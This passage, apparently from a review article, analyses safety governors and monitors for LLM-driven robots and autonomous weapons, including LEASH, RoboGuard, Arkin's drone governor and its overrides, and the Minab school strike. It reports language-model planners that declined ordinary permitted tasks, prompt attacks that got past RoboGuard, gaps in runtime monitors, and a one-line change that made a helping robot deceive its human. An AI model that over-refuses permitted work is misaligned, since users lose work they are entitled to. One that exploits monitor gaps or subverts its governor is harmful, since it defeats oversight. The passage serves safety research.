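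It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the governor. LEASH also gives the planner a written policy of 13 safety rules, which the planners in the comparison runs lacked. The gate that screens tasks blocked only about half of the unsafe ones, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the gates separately, citing the cost of thousands of extra runs. But testing one planner with the policy alone would take 276 simulated runs, or about $220 in model fees at their estimate of $0.79 a run, plus the labour of judging the results.

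The gates may also have stopped some acceptable work. In tasks where the robot had to remember a danger from an earlier round, such as a hot pan, GPT-6 Astra did no harm even without LEASH. Adding LEASH reduced its safe success rate from 67% to 49%. Nobody labelled the blocked actions, so the logs don't show how many were acceptable.

A governor also can't make an overly cautious planner less cautious. On the real arm, the four better planners never managed to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand or put a knife down beside it, with or without LEASH, usually because they declined to start.

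### Watching an action after it starts

Most of these checks come before the robot moves, but a person may walk into its path a second later. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a governor that also monitors the action as it happens. The planner, which may be a language model, has to request a listed capability such as grasping. Each capability's record lists the permissions it needs, its risk level and the settings where it is allowed. Hand-written rules then allow, modify or deny the request, or refer it to a person. Once the action starts, a monitor can pause or stop it, return the robot to a safe state, or hand control to a person.

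In 1,000 simulated trials, this governor blocked 96.2% of unauthorised requests and no authorised ones, while a simpler set of fixed rules blocked 59.5%. After an action had started, the monitor detected 61.3% of violations, and the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases. The monitor's detection rate was lowest for people coming too close, at 24.8%, largely because it took proximity into account only in settings designated as shared with people.

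The 61.3% mostly reflects an assumption about how well the monitor works. The simulated monitor detects each violation with a preset probability, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 between settings and averages 0.6, and doesn't interpret any sensor data. The experiment therefore shows what would happen with a monitor of that quality, which still has to be built.

Qin and colleagues also found that filters modelled on AutoRT and RoboGuard blocked just as many unauthorised requests, but detected no violations during an action. These copies apply fixed rules, so the comparison doesn't test the original systems' language models or RoboGuard's ability to write new constraints when the map changes. Still, a filter that checks only plans will miss a hazard that appears during a movement.

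### Hand-written, learned and mixed governors

The purest hand-written approach applies the rules while a language model is writing a command. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026), software sets the probability of every forbidden next word or symbol to zero, so the model can't produce a command outside an approved grammar. The worked example is drug dosing for children with cancer. Sharma acknowledges that a harmful command will still go through if it fits the grammar, and that the audit log will show no violation. Sharma aims for a delay of less than a millisecond but has not yet tested this on production hardware.

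Systems that researchers have tested show the trade-offs more clearly:

| Governor | What it covers | Measured errors | Delay | What an inspector can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: SLEEC rules for the rehabilitation robot | Conditions the designers listed | None in 750 cases, judged by its own rules | 76 milliseconds on average | The rule that applied |
| Learned: LEASH's task gate | Whatever the model recognises in the images and instruction | Passed about half of the unsafe tasks | 1.5 to 2 seconds per check | A score, with no reason |
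| Mixed: RoboGuard | The designers' general rules, applied to whatever is on the map | Let 2.3% of automated attacks succeed | One language-model call per check | The model's reasoning and the formal constraints |

The error rates come from very different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three approaches. For instance, the rehabilitation robot got a perfect score even though it overlooks an injured patient in some of the test cases.

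Two seconds is a long delay for a governor that has to stop a moving arm, but it matters little before a slow task. LEASH lengthened the average run by only 1.7%, because the planners already took about four minutes. Qin and colleagues measured their hand-written checks at about half a microsecond, although passing messages between a real robot's components would take much longer.

A mixed governor seems the best choice for a robot that must work in places its designers haven't seen. A person can read a constraint such as "do not go to region 3" and notice that region 4, where a child is playing, has none. A person can't check a score of 0.62 in this way. Where designers already know of a danger and the robot can sense it reliably, a hand-written limit is even better, since it is faster and doesn't depend on a model's interpretation.

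### Do the governor and the robot make the same mistakes?

Suppose a planner proposes something unsafe in 10% of dangerous situations, and its governor misses 10% of unsafe proposals. If the errors are independent, 1% of those situations end in an unsafe action. If both models overlook the same hazards, the governor approves everything the planner gets wrong, and the figure stays at 10%. In general,

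P(unsafe action) = P(planner errs) × P(governor misses it, given that the planner erred).

A governor's average error rate can be misleading, because the cases that matter are those the planner has already gotten wrong. Google DeepMind compares its layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Adding a layer helps only if it catches errors that the other layers miss.

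RoboGuard worked well against attacks even though its planner and governor ran on the same model. The attacker's prompt misled only the planner, so the two were unlikely to fail together. Without an attack, both may make the same mistake, since a model that doesn't recognise a hammer as a weapon when it plans may not recognise it when it checks. The results hint at this, as RoboGuard let through about one in forty harmful plans under automated attack but about one in seven of those from plain requests. However, so few plain requests got past the planner that the difference could easily be chance.

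Using another developer's model as the governor may not help much, because Sun and colleagues found that models from all three companies missed the same hazards. In the simulated trials where models controlled the robot, none of them refused to put a compressed-air can on a burner or a power bank in water.

Changing what the model has to do made more difference. When the researchers listed the objects and asked for a plan in text, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples. When the models had the same list but controlled the robot's arms, they never refused it. This is encouraging for governors, because judging a written plan is more like answering in text than like controlling a robot's arms.

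The LEASH experiments suggest the same thing. GPT-6 Luna caused harm in 61% of its runs as a planner, but when it reviewed GPT-6 Astra's work, its task gate was the most accurate of the three that the team tried. Part of this contrast is due to Luna's clumsy movements rather than its judgement. Luna was also too slow for regular use as a reviewer, taking about 12 seconds per check. Zhu and colleagues did not have Luna review its own plans. Researchers could measure shared errors directly by pairing each planner with several reviewers, including itself, and counting how often planner and reviewer both miss the same hazard.

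## What happens when the situation differs from the one it was built for?

A governor keeps applying the same rules and thresholds when the situation changes, and it usually can't detect that they no longer fit. It can permit an attack on civilians or leave a patient without help even when its software works exactly as designed. Depending on the cause, the remedy may be a new rule, a better classifier or an updated map.

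*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* uses a rifle to explain the general problem. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a swamp, and more often still in a sandy desert. It also matters whether the soldier clears the sand out. The article concludes that nobody can give a weapon a single reliability score, and that we should ask how reliable it is for a particular task with a particular user. A governor's error rate likewise holds only for conditions like those of the test.

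### Recognition errors and the mix of people

Arkin's governor relies on accurate target discrimination, which his group called "a major assumption" of its research. Dennis and Fisher consider evidential reasoning "particularly under-explored" in machine ethics as a whole.

Even when a classifier is accurate, many of the people it flags can be civilians if combatants are rare. Suppose that 1 person in 20 is a combatant and that the classifier correctly identifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. Among 10,000 people there are 500 combatants and 9,500 civilians. The classifier flags 475 of the combatants and 5% of the civilians, which is another 475 people, so only half of the people it flags are combatants.

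In general, if a is the classifier's accuracy on each group and p is the share of combatants,

P(combatant, given a flag) = ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)).

With a fixed at 95%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Share of combatants | Combatants flagged per 10,000 people | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 5 | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
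| 1 in 20 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A developer who tested this classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians could truthfully report that 95% of the people it flagged were combatants. In a town where 1 person in 100 is a combatant, about five in six of the people it flagged would be civilians. This is a good reason to prefer, as Arkin does, using autonomous weapons in wars between states rather than in counter-insurgency.

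A certainty threshold like the one in Arkin's prototype has the same weakness. Suppose the perception software's certainty λ is accurate when half of the people are combatants. If the share changes to p, the correct certainty λ′ satisfies

λ′ / (1 − λ′) = λ / (1 − λ) × p / (1 − p).

With a threshold of 0.9 and 1 combatant in 20, someone who just reaches the threshold has only a 32% chance of being a combatant. To be 90% sure, the commander would have to raise the threshold to about 0.994. A threshold chosen for the town would be too strict at the front, where the drone would pass up many lawful targets.

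A commander can adjust the threshold to the local mix of combatants and civilians, but has to estimate that mix, and it can change within an hour when a market opens. A second, independent source of evidence helps more. In the example with 1 combatant in 20, if another sensor is also right 95% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, about 451 combatants and 24 civilians remain flagged, so 95% of the flagged people are combatants. Two pictures from the same camera aren't independent, because a spade that looks like a rifle in one will probably look like a rifle in the other. Intercepted radio traffic or several hours of observation would be more independent.

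The classifier's accuracy can also change. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report on Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting software. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and less than 30% in bad weather or other adverse conditions. Human analysts identified 84% correctly overall. Newer versions may do better, but any system that relies on cameras is likely to do worse in fog. A governor can allow for this by prohibiting attacks whenever visibility is below the range in which the developers tested the classifier.

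### Out-of-date records and the Minab school

A rule against attacking schools works only if the governor's evidence shows that the building is a school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. No governor is known to have been involved, but the reported error would have caused one to fail.

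The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building was separated from the base by a fence put up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Just Security describes a preliminary US inquiry that found American forces probably responsible and attributed the strike to the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the target.

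Much of this comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. The role of AI is disputed. A Chinese summary of American press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), lists over-reliance on AI among the causes Pentagon investigators identified. Some staff at US Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. Both accounts could be right if the software passed on an old record and staff assumed it had checked the record's age.

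In the Iran war, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and suggested which units and munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven is not a governor, but if a governor had checked the strike against the same database, it would have found a naval facility and no school, so its rule about schools would not have applied.

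Human approval fails in the same way. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. A governor therefore adds little protection to human review if both rely on the same record.

The best remedy is to date every piece of evidence and treat old evidence as missing. The rule "do not attack a listed school" would become "do not attack a building unless someone has confirmed its use in the past 30 days", or whatever period military lawyers think suitable. The governor would then block the attack if its database was out of date.

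US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking one target's record takes an analyst half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 analysts working around the clock. But buildings don't move, so an army that plans a war for months can spread the checks over that time. It could also start with a random sample of 100 records. If analysts found three errors in the sample, they should expect about 30 in the full list and postpone the strikes until they had found them.

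At Minab, however, the main problem may have been ignored warnings rather than a failure to detect old data. According to CNN, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, for the sake of "expediency". If that is correct, the military had warnings but no rule that stopped the strike until someone dealt with them, and a governor could supply that rule. The rule would also have a basis in law, because the laws of war require all feasible precautions and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take them.

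Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies what the military does now. He also thinks militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Lewis wants armies to assess the effects of their strikes afterwards, which would also show how often their records are wrong.

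### Situations that no rule covers

Accurate and current evidence doesn't help if no rule uses it. De Sanctis and colleagues describe this problem formally in their work on the rehabilitation robot. They take Σ to be the set of all possible states of the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby, described only by the features that matter ethically. They divide Σ into three regions:

| Region | Is the robot's behaviour acceptable? | Can it be corrected? |
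|---|---|---|
| Ethics-respectful | Yes | No correction needed |
| Ethics-critical | Possibly not | Yes, by carrying out the obligations in the rules |
| Ethics-disregarding | No | No |

A robot can end up in the ethics-disregarding region because it has no rules, because its rules are incomplete, or because it doesn't carry out an obligation. Incomplete rules are the hardest to notice, because the enforcer produces no obligation either when a patient is fine or when a patient has a problem the rules don't mention. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their own rules may not capture every ethically relevant situation.

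Several of the nine rules tell the robot to alert a nurse, but none covers what to do if the nurse doesn't answer. This may rarely matter in a well-staffed rehabilitation centre, but in a patient's home the robot could follow every rule correctly and still get no help. The team expects that other domains would require additional rules. A rule for this case would be easy to write, because the rule language already allows a deadline with a fallback, which the team uses for waking a patient at mealtime. A designer could add that if no nurse replies within five minutes, the robot calls the emergency services.

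Noticing the gap is the difficult part. The team's software can detect rules that contradict one another and rules that never apply. If each of the 23 clauses had its own yes-or-no condition, a computer could search all 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million. But none would include an unanswered call, because no condition represents it.

People who know the setting are more likely to find such gaps. Before a robot moves to a private home, a home-care nurse could go through an ordinary day and night with the designers and ask what the robot would do at each point. During a supervised trial, the robot could record what it did when no rule applied, and a nurse could review a sample of those records. A language model might also flag some unlisted hazards, but with the error rates of learned governors. For actions that could cause serious injury, designers can list what the robot is allowed to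 do and have it refer everything else to a person.

### Choosing the rules for the setting

Designers can also write separate rules for each setting, but then a person or the system has to decide which ones apply. With simple weapons, the user decides. An anti-radiation missile generally homes in on the strongest radio source within its search area and can't distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present, it may destroy the civilian one. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* calls this "predictable misbehavior" and blames the people who used the missile in the wrong place. That is fair if they knew what was there, but relying on the user's decision leaves no protection if the situation changes after launch.

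In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis and colleagues let the software select the values for its current context. They define a situation as one particular time, place and set of circumstances, and a context as a group of similar situations in which the same values apply. The designer describes each context with a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard formula φ is a logical statement that is true when the system is in that context, and the update function f changes the system's values to suit it.

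Their simplest example is a home that saves electricity. Every ten minutes, it checks whether a light is on and calculates the value of switching it off. Having the lights off is always worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening but 0 at night, when people are assumed to be asleep.

| Context | Effect of switching off the light | Value | What the home does |
|---|---|---|---|
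| Day | People can still see | 1 | Switches it off |
| Evening | Poor visibility | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leaves it on |
| Night | Poor visibility | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switches it off |

These values would leave anyone reading at 2 a.m. in the dark. A larger example uses the guard "night and awake" and gives being able to see a positive value in that context. The guard has to describe what matters, which here is whether people are awake.

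The larger system, called JUNO, controls the lights and a games console and can evacuate the house. In each cycle it updates its beliefs from its sensors, works out which contexts apply, adjusts its default values to match and chooses an action. It starts from the defaults every time, so the night's values don't carry over into the morning. Leaving the house normally has a small negative value, but in a fire this becomes zero. The same change would let the smart home in Dennis's other example evacuate people.

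Dennis and colleagues ran JUNO with two ethical theories. The utilitarian version turned on the games console to quiet noisy children whenever a parent wanted to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The other version applied Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means to someone else's end. It turned on the console only when the parent was wrapping presents, because the children would benefit from the presents. This version could only veto actions, so on a quiet evening it had no basis for choosing between turning on the lights and evacuating the house. The team therefore had the utilitarian version choose among the permitted actions.

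The team then used model checking to prove the property

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate)),

which means that whenever the system believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. The checker considered every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change, and the property held for both theories. This is a real advantage over testing each set of values separately, which would miss faults that appear only when contexts overlap or follow one another.

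The proof has two limits. "Eventually" doesn't set a deadline, so an evacuation that starts an hour late would satisfy the property. The system also treats anything it has no record of as false, so it behaves the same way when the smoke alarm is broken as when there is no fire.

Contexts can also conflict. Suppose a designer sets the value of being able to see to 0 at night and to 10 in a fire, when people need light to escape. If a fire starts at night, both contexts apply and the values clash. Dennis and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that contexts that can occur together assign the same value to anything they both cover. The designer could meet this requirement by changing the condition for the night context to "night and no fire". They leave open how a system should resolve a conflict that its designers have not removed.

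The rehabilitation robot selects some of its rules by the time of day. De Sanctis and colleagues give 12:30 to 1:00 p.m. as an example of mealtime. If an exercise session overruns and the patient asks for lunch at 1:05, the robot applies the rule for food requests outside mealtimes. Unless his glucose is low, it explains why he can't eat. It would be better to select the rule based on whether the patient has had lunch.

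If a weapon's governor can't determine which of several contexts applies, it can enforce the prohibitions from all of them, because extra prohibitions can only block more attacks. Obligations can't be combined this way, because one context may require a door to be open while another requires it to be shut. The approach also assumes that blocking an action is safe.

### When refusing does harm

If JUNO finds no permissible action, it does nothing, which is the only action that does not have to pass its ethical test. This default is reasonable for a lighting system, and usually for a weapon too, since the law seldom requires an attack. But holding fire can lead to deaths if the target is about to kill someone.

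A care robot can endanger a patient by refusing a request. If a patient with low glucose asks for food outside mealtimes, the rehabilitation robot provides an approved snack and informs the nurse. But if the patient's smartwatch has a flat battery and the software treats the missing glucose reading as "not low", the robot will refuse food to someone who urgently needs it. An unnecessary snack would usually do much less harm, so when the robot has no reading, it should offer a snack and ask the nurse to check.

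Missing evidence should therefore stop an attack but not a snack. The difference comes from the harm that each kind of error does. Let q be the probability that a proposed action is unacceptable, H the harm if the governor wrongly permits it, and h the harm if the governor wrongly blocks it. Blocking does less harm on average when qH > (1 − q)h, or equivalently when

q > h / (H + h).

If wrongly permitting an attack is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking it, the governor should block whenever q, the probability that the attack is impermissible, is above 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should block only when q is above 50%. A care robot that used the weapon's 1% threshold would refuse many requests it ought to grant. People still have to judge how bad each error is, and the answer can differ between patients.

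A moving vehicle may not be able to stop safely, so a governor that stops a car because it falsely detects a pedestrian could cause a crash. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) and another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, his car covers 45 metres before he starts to brake. If he then brakes just as hard as the first car, he will hit it.

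An aircraft can't stop in the air. If a governor had vetoed both turns in ETHAN's emergency, the aircraft would have stayed on course for a possible collision. ETHAN avoids this by treating "continue" as one of the plans to compare.

The best general remedy is to treat refusal as an action with consequences and to define a safe alternative for each context. A drone can hold fire, while a car may have to slow down gradually and pull over. The rehabilitation robot already tells the nurse when it lets a patient in REM sleep miss a meal. This works as long as a nurse is available, but designers can't assume that in a private home.

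### Narrow and broad contexts

A narrow setting makes most of these problems easier to manage. A nurse can check all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no conditions, but not the million or so combinations of 20 conditions. In a narrow setting, developers can also measure the classifier's accuracy with the people and weather it will encounter.

But narrowing the context adds assumptions, and any of them can fail. Suppose a governor's rules depend on ten assumptions, for example that the building has no civilians in it, the map is current and the weather is clear. If each has a 99% chance of holding throughout a mission and they fail independently, all ten hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the system operates outside its intended context on roughly 10% of missions. With only three such assumptions, the figure is about 3%.

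*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes a very narrow context, in which an autonomous system clears an enemy trench within a short period and cannot operate anywhere else. The article argues that this may be permissible without direct human oversight, because soldiers who shell a trench don't make further judgements during the attack either. The comparison is fairly persuasive for civilians, who are unlikely to be in the trench, but weaker for soldiers who surrender. A distant gun crew can't see them raise their hands, but a robot in the trench may be a few metres away. Even in this narrow context, the governor needs a rule about surrender and sensors that can recognise it.

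Designers can also combine several narrow contexts in one system, as Dennis and colleagues do, and add a safe response for when none of them applies. Each set of rules stays short enough to read, and software can check the contexts for conflicts. Comparing every pair takes 10 checks for five contexts and 190 for 20 contexts, which a computer can do easily. However, selecting a context introduces a new source of error, because a governor that misidentifies the context will apply the wrong rules even if the rest of it works correctly.

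How narrow the context should be depends on what the system can do once outside it. A drone that flies into untested weather can hold fire and return to base, though it must abandon the mission. Its designers can therefore choose a very narrow context, provided the drone can detect when it has left that context. A care robot alone with a patient at night may have no safe way to stop helping, so its designers need either broader rules or a person who can reach the patient in time.

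## Whose rules does a governor enforce, and who can overrule it?

A governor enforces the rules of whoever installed it, and they can usually change those rules or remove the governor. In Arkin's design, military lawyers and commanders supply the rules and developers translate them into logic. Two authorised people together can make an armed drone fire even after the governor has blocked it from firing. This arrangement can stop a single reckless operator, but it does much less to restrain an army that wants weaker rules.

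### Overriding Arkin's governor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe two overrides. One allows an attack that the governor has forbidden, and the other stops an attack that it has approved. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the second was "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". A single operator can use it immediately, without giving a reason.

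Overruling a refusal takes longer. The operator's screen lists each prohibition that the attack would break, with a plain explanation and, on request, the relevant law. The operator has to check off each prohibition. Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must then send separate coded authorisations. The system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Changing the laws of war in the governor's long-term memory also requires two people, so one person can't delete the rule about cultural landmarks.

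Arkin and colleagues allow for this override because Walzer accepted that leaders may have to break the laws of war when facing an "imminent catastrophe". They want humans to make that choice and bear the guilt for it. But they generally advise against the override, and suggest designers might be wise to omit it so that the drone "can only err on the side of not firing". That seems right for a drone that hunts convoys, because an army facing a catastrophe has other weapons, and soldiers under pressure would be able to use the override every day.

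The published logic also has a flaw. Both overrides reverse the governor's decision, so if G is the governor's permission and V is the override, the weapon can fire when exactly one of them is true. Suppose an operator presses the red button to stop an approved attack, and the governor then detects a hospital and withdraws its permission. G is now false but V is still true, so the weapon can fire unless another check prevents it. It would be safer to keep a stop signal S separate from a two-key permit P, and to allow fire only if ¬S ∧ (G ∨ P).

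An army can loosen the rules without an override. Raising the convoy's necessity level from 2 to 5 removes the upper limit on civilian harm, and Arkin and colleagues don't describe a second key for changing that level. Matthias thinks "ethical advisor" would be a better name for a module that the military can adjust in this way.

### The responsibility advisor

Before a mission, a component called the responsibility advisor makes the operator review the rules and accept responsibility for them. Arkin and colleagues partly built it into MissionLab. It works in five steps:

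1. Check the operator's name, military number and date of last training.
2. Let the operator choose from missions that a superior has already approved.
3. Show each obligation to use force in plain text, followed by news cases that raise similar issues.
4. Show any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. Ask the operator to type his name to accept responsibility, then pass the constraints to the governor.

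For the funeral mission, the advisor shows the operator that the drone must attack the listed targets but may not attack them near cultural property. This gives him a chance to object before launch, when there is time to think. But he proceeds by clicking "next", and people often click through notices they haven't understood. The advisor also depends on him remembering every prohibition that hasn't changed since his training.

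The group tested the advisor by having an experimenter play a naive user on two missions, one based on the Taliban funeral and the other on the Apache helicopter attack. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. This shows the software works, but not that it changes anyone's decisions. The group was still running experiments on that question when it published. One useful measure would be whether operators who had used the advisor could predict which attacks the governor would block.

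### Simulated guilt

The ethical adaptor takes weapons away from a drone that has done more harm than expected. After each attack, the drone compares the damage it observes with the governor's earlier estimate. If civilian casualties, friendly casualties or damage to buildings exceed the estimate by more than a set threshold, a number called "guilt" goes up. Criticism from human operators can also raise it. Arkin and colleagues stress that the drone doesn't feel anything.

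The amount added is

guilt = a(σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ − θ).

Each β measures one kind of harm, and the matching σ is its weight. Operator input sets τ, and θ is a threshold specific to the robot. The factor a is 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

In the published demonstration, a simulated rotorcraft patrols between two kill zones. It drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm, but ground forces find two dead civilians and the drone detects a badly damaged building. The calculation leaves out τ and θ:

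| Harm | Weight | Amount | Weight × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The third amount is 1, although two people died, because the software counts the steps between damage categories, and "none" to "low" is one step. The total is 77, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 57.75. This exceeds the threshold for guided bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the second kill zone the drone has to use a Hellfire missile, which again kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until people review the mission or override the adaptor, though the drone can still do reconnaissance.

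In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0 × ∞ gives "not a number" instead of 0, and a test of whether that value exceeds a threshold is always false. A literal version of the formula would therefore fail to disable any weapon after an attack with no friendly casualties, however many civilians had died. The prototype evidently handled this case differently.

The weights make the adaptor respond much more to unexpected deaths than to expected ones. If the governor had predicted the two deaths and the target's importance had allowed them, they would have added at most 1.5 points. The drone could then have made 66 such attacks, killing 132 civilians, without reaching 100 points. A single friendly casualty would have disabled every weapon immediately. The group chose these numbers as arbitrary placeholders, but an army that chose real ones might well value its own soldiers far more than foreign civilians.

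Withdrawing weapons from a drone whose damage estimates keep proving wrong is still a sensible precaution. Guilt can only rise during a mission, so the adaptor can only make the drone less destructive. But the adaptor depends on someone noticing the harm, and a drone can't count people buried under rubble. The design also includes a review after the mission that could add prohibitions, but the group had not built this review. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin reports results only from simulation and hopes to add compassion and remorse to robots that care for children or older people.

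### Matthias's critique

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calls the comparison between an ethical governor and a steam engine governor "dangerously misleading", partly because of a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. But an army wants to win, and a governor that refuses to fire may get in the way. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he added that impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy, so an army would prefer an interpretation that favours itself.

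Arkin's best reply is that the two keys and the reports to lawyers make loosening the rules difficult and visible. Armies also have their own reasons to obey the law, such as discipline and the support of allies. US forces decided against bombing the Taliban funeral without software to stop them. "Impossible" is therefore too strong. But Arkin's safeguards work best when an operator wants to break rules that his commanders want to keep. Commanders who want looser rules control both keys and can stop the software from reporting to anyone outside.

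Matthias also argues that moral behaviour isn't a matter of correcting deviations from a fixed value, such as an engine's proper speed, and that the comparison leaves out conscience and dissent. Correcting deviations describes the adaptor better than the governor, which simply blocks an attack. As for conscience, Arkin doesn't claim to have built a moral agent. In his chapter for UNODA, he notes that he doesn't use "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense, which involves free will.

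Arkin and colleagues answer "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a robot should refuse an unethical order. Grimal and Pollard consider a future machine that might refuse orders for being immoral as well as for being unlawful. Arkin's drone, however, can refuse only what its constraints prohibit. Matthias reminded Reisener and Lehr of Germans who saved lives by refusing orders under the Nazis, and of soldiers in the Arab Spring who would not shoot at their fellow citizens. Regimes like these would have left out the constraints that a drone would need to refuse such orders.

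This is his strongest point, but disobedience can also be criminal. Some of the troops in the Iraq survey admitted mistreating civilians, against their orders. A reliable governor would prevent both crimes committed against orders and refusals to obey criminal orders. It should therefore improve conduct in armies whose commanders respect the law and worsen it where they don't. Arkin compares his robot with soldiers under law-abiding commanders, so his argument doesn't carry over to other armies.

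Matthias also argues that Arkin confuses laws, military orders and morality. He illustrates the problem with rules of engagement for Kosovo quoted in Arkin's book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, but another makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, which Matthias thinks would include civilian planes. He concludes that such contradictory rules can't serve as binding instructions.

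Arkin's algorithm can resolve this contradiction because it tests prohibitions before obligations. It would refuse to attack an airliner, even under an order to attack enemy aircraft, if the evidence showed the plane was civilian. The broader charge is harder to answer. Arkin and colleagues contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war and rules of engagement "does indeed exhibit compassion", because the law already contains much of it. But the law permits some attacks that a compassionate person would refuse to make, and rules of engagement are orders that serve a military aim, so it would be more accurate to claim only that the robot obeys the law.

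Finally, Matthias objects that the rules are not subject to public scrutiny or democratic control. He told Reisener and Lehr that a closed circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement, and that only a few developers know what the code will do. In his view, even the enemy has a legitimate interest in inspecting the code. Arkin can reply that his constraints are explicit and that the advisor displays them in plain language. They are therefore open to inspection in principle, but in his design soldiers and military lawyers are the people who read them.

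Armies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who knew the safety distance around a museum could park its tanks just within that distance. But the constraints from the laws of war restate public treaties, so an army could publish their wording and let outside inspectors with security clearance check the distances, the damage limits and the code. This would answer much of the objection without revealing the plan for any mission.

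### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily someone could turn a governor against the person it was meant to help. Their governor, the Ethical Layer, predicts the outcome of each action and scores it. They tested it with two NAO humanoid robots playing a version of the shell game. One robot stood in for a human and had to walk to one of two "buttons" on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other, its assistant, knew the answer.

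The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. For each option, the layer predicted where both robots would end up. It then scored each robot by its final distance from the wrong button, using the same formula as for distance from danger. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and approaches 1 far from it.

Let q_h be the stand-in's score and q_r the assistant's own. One line of code determined which score the assistant tried to maximise:

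- With q_h, the assistant was helpful. It pointed to the correct button if the stand-in was heading for the wrong one.
- With q_r, it was competitive. It walked to the correct button itself, whatever the stand-in did.
- With −q_h, it was aggressive. It pointed to the wrong button if the stand-in was heading for the correct one.

Suppose the buttons are 1.5 metres apart. The scores for the helpful and aggressive versions are then:

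| Stand-in is heading for | Assistant's action | Helpful score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | Do nothing | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Wrong button | Point to correct button | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correct button | Do nothing | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correct button | Point to wrong button | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The assistant takes the action with the higher score. The aggressive version therefore stays still while the stand-in is making a mistake and intervenes only to cause one, even though it gains nothing from either.

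Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each version and each starting direction, or 18 in all. That is too few to establish how reliably each version works, but enough to show that the change is possible, which is what the argument depends on. The experiment makes deception look easier than it would be with a person, because the researchers programmed the stand-in to go wherever the assistant pointed. A person who had lost twice would probably stop taking advice.

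Arkin's prototype has a component that someone could reverse in a similar way. Its damage search looks for the release position with the least estimated harm, and changing "least" to "most" would make it choose the most harmful position that the limit allowed. His prohibitions are less useful to an attacker. Deleting the rule about cemeteries would let through attacks that the controller had already proposed, but it wouldn't make the drone seek out cemeteries to attack. A governor that only vetoes is therefore less dangerous to lose control of than one that predicts and ranks harm, although it can't step in to help.

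### Who answers for a permitted harm?

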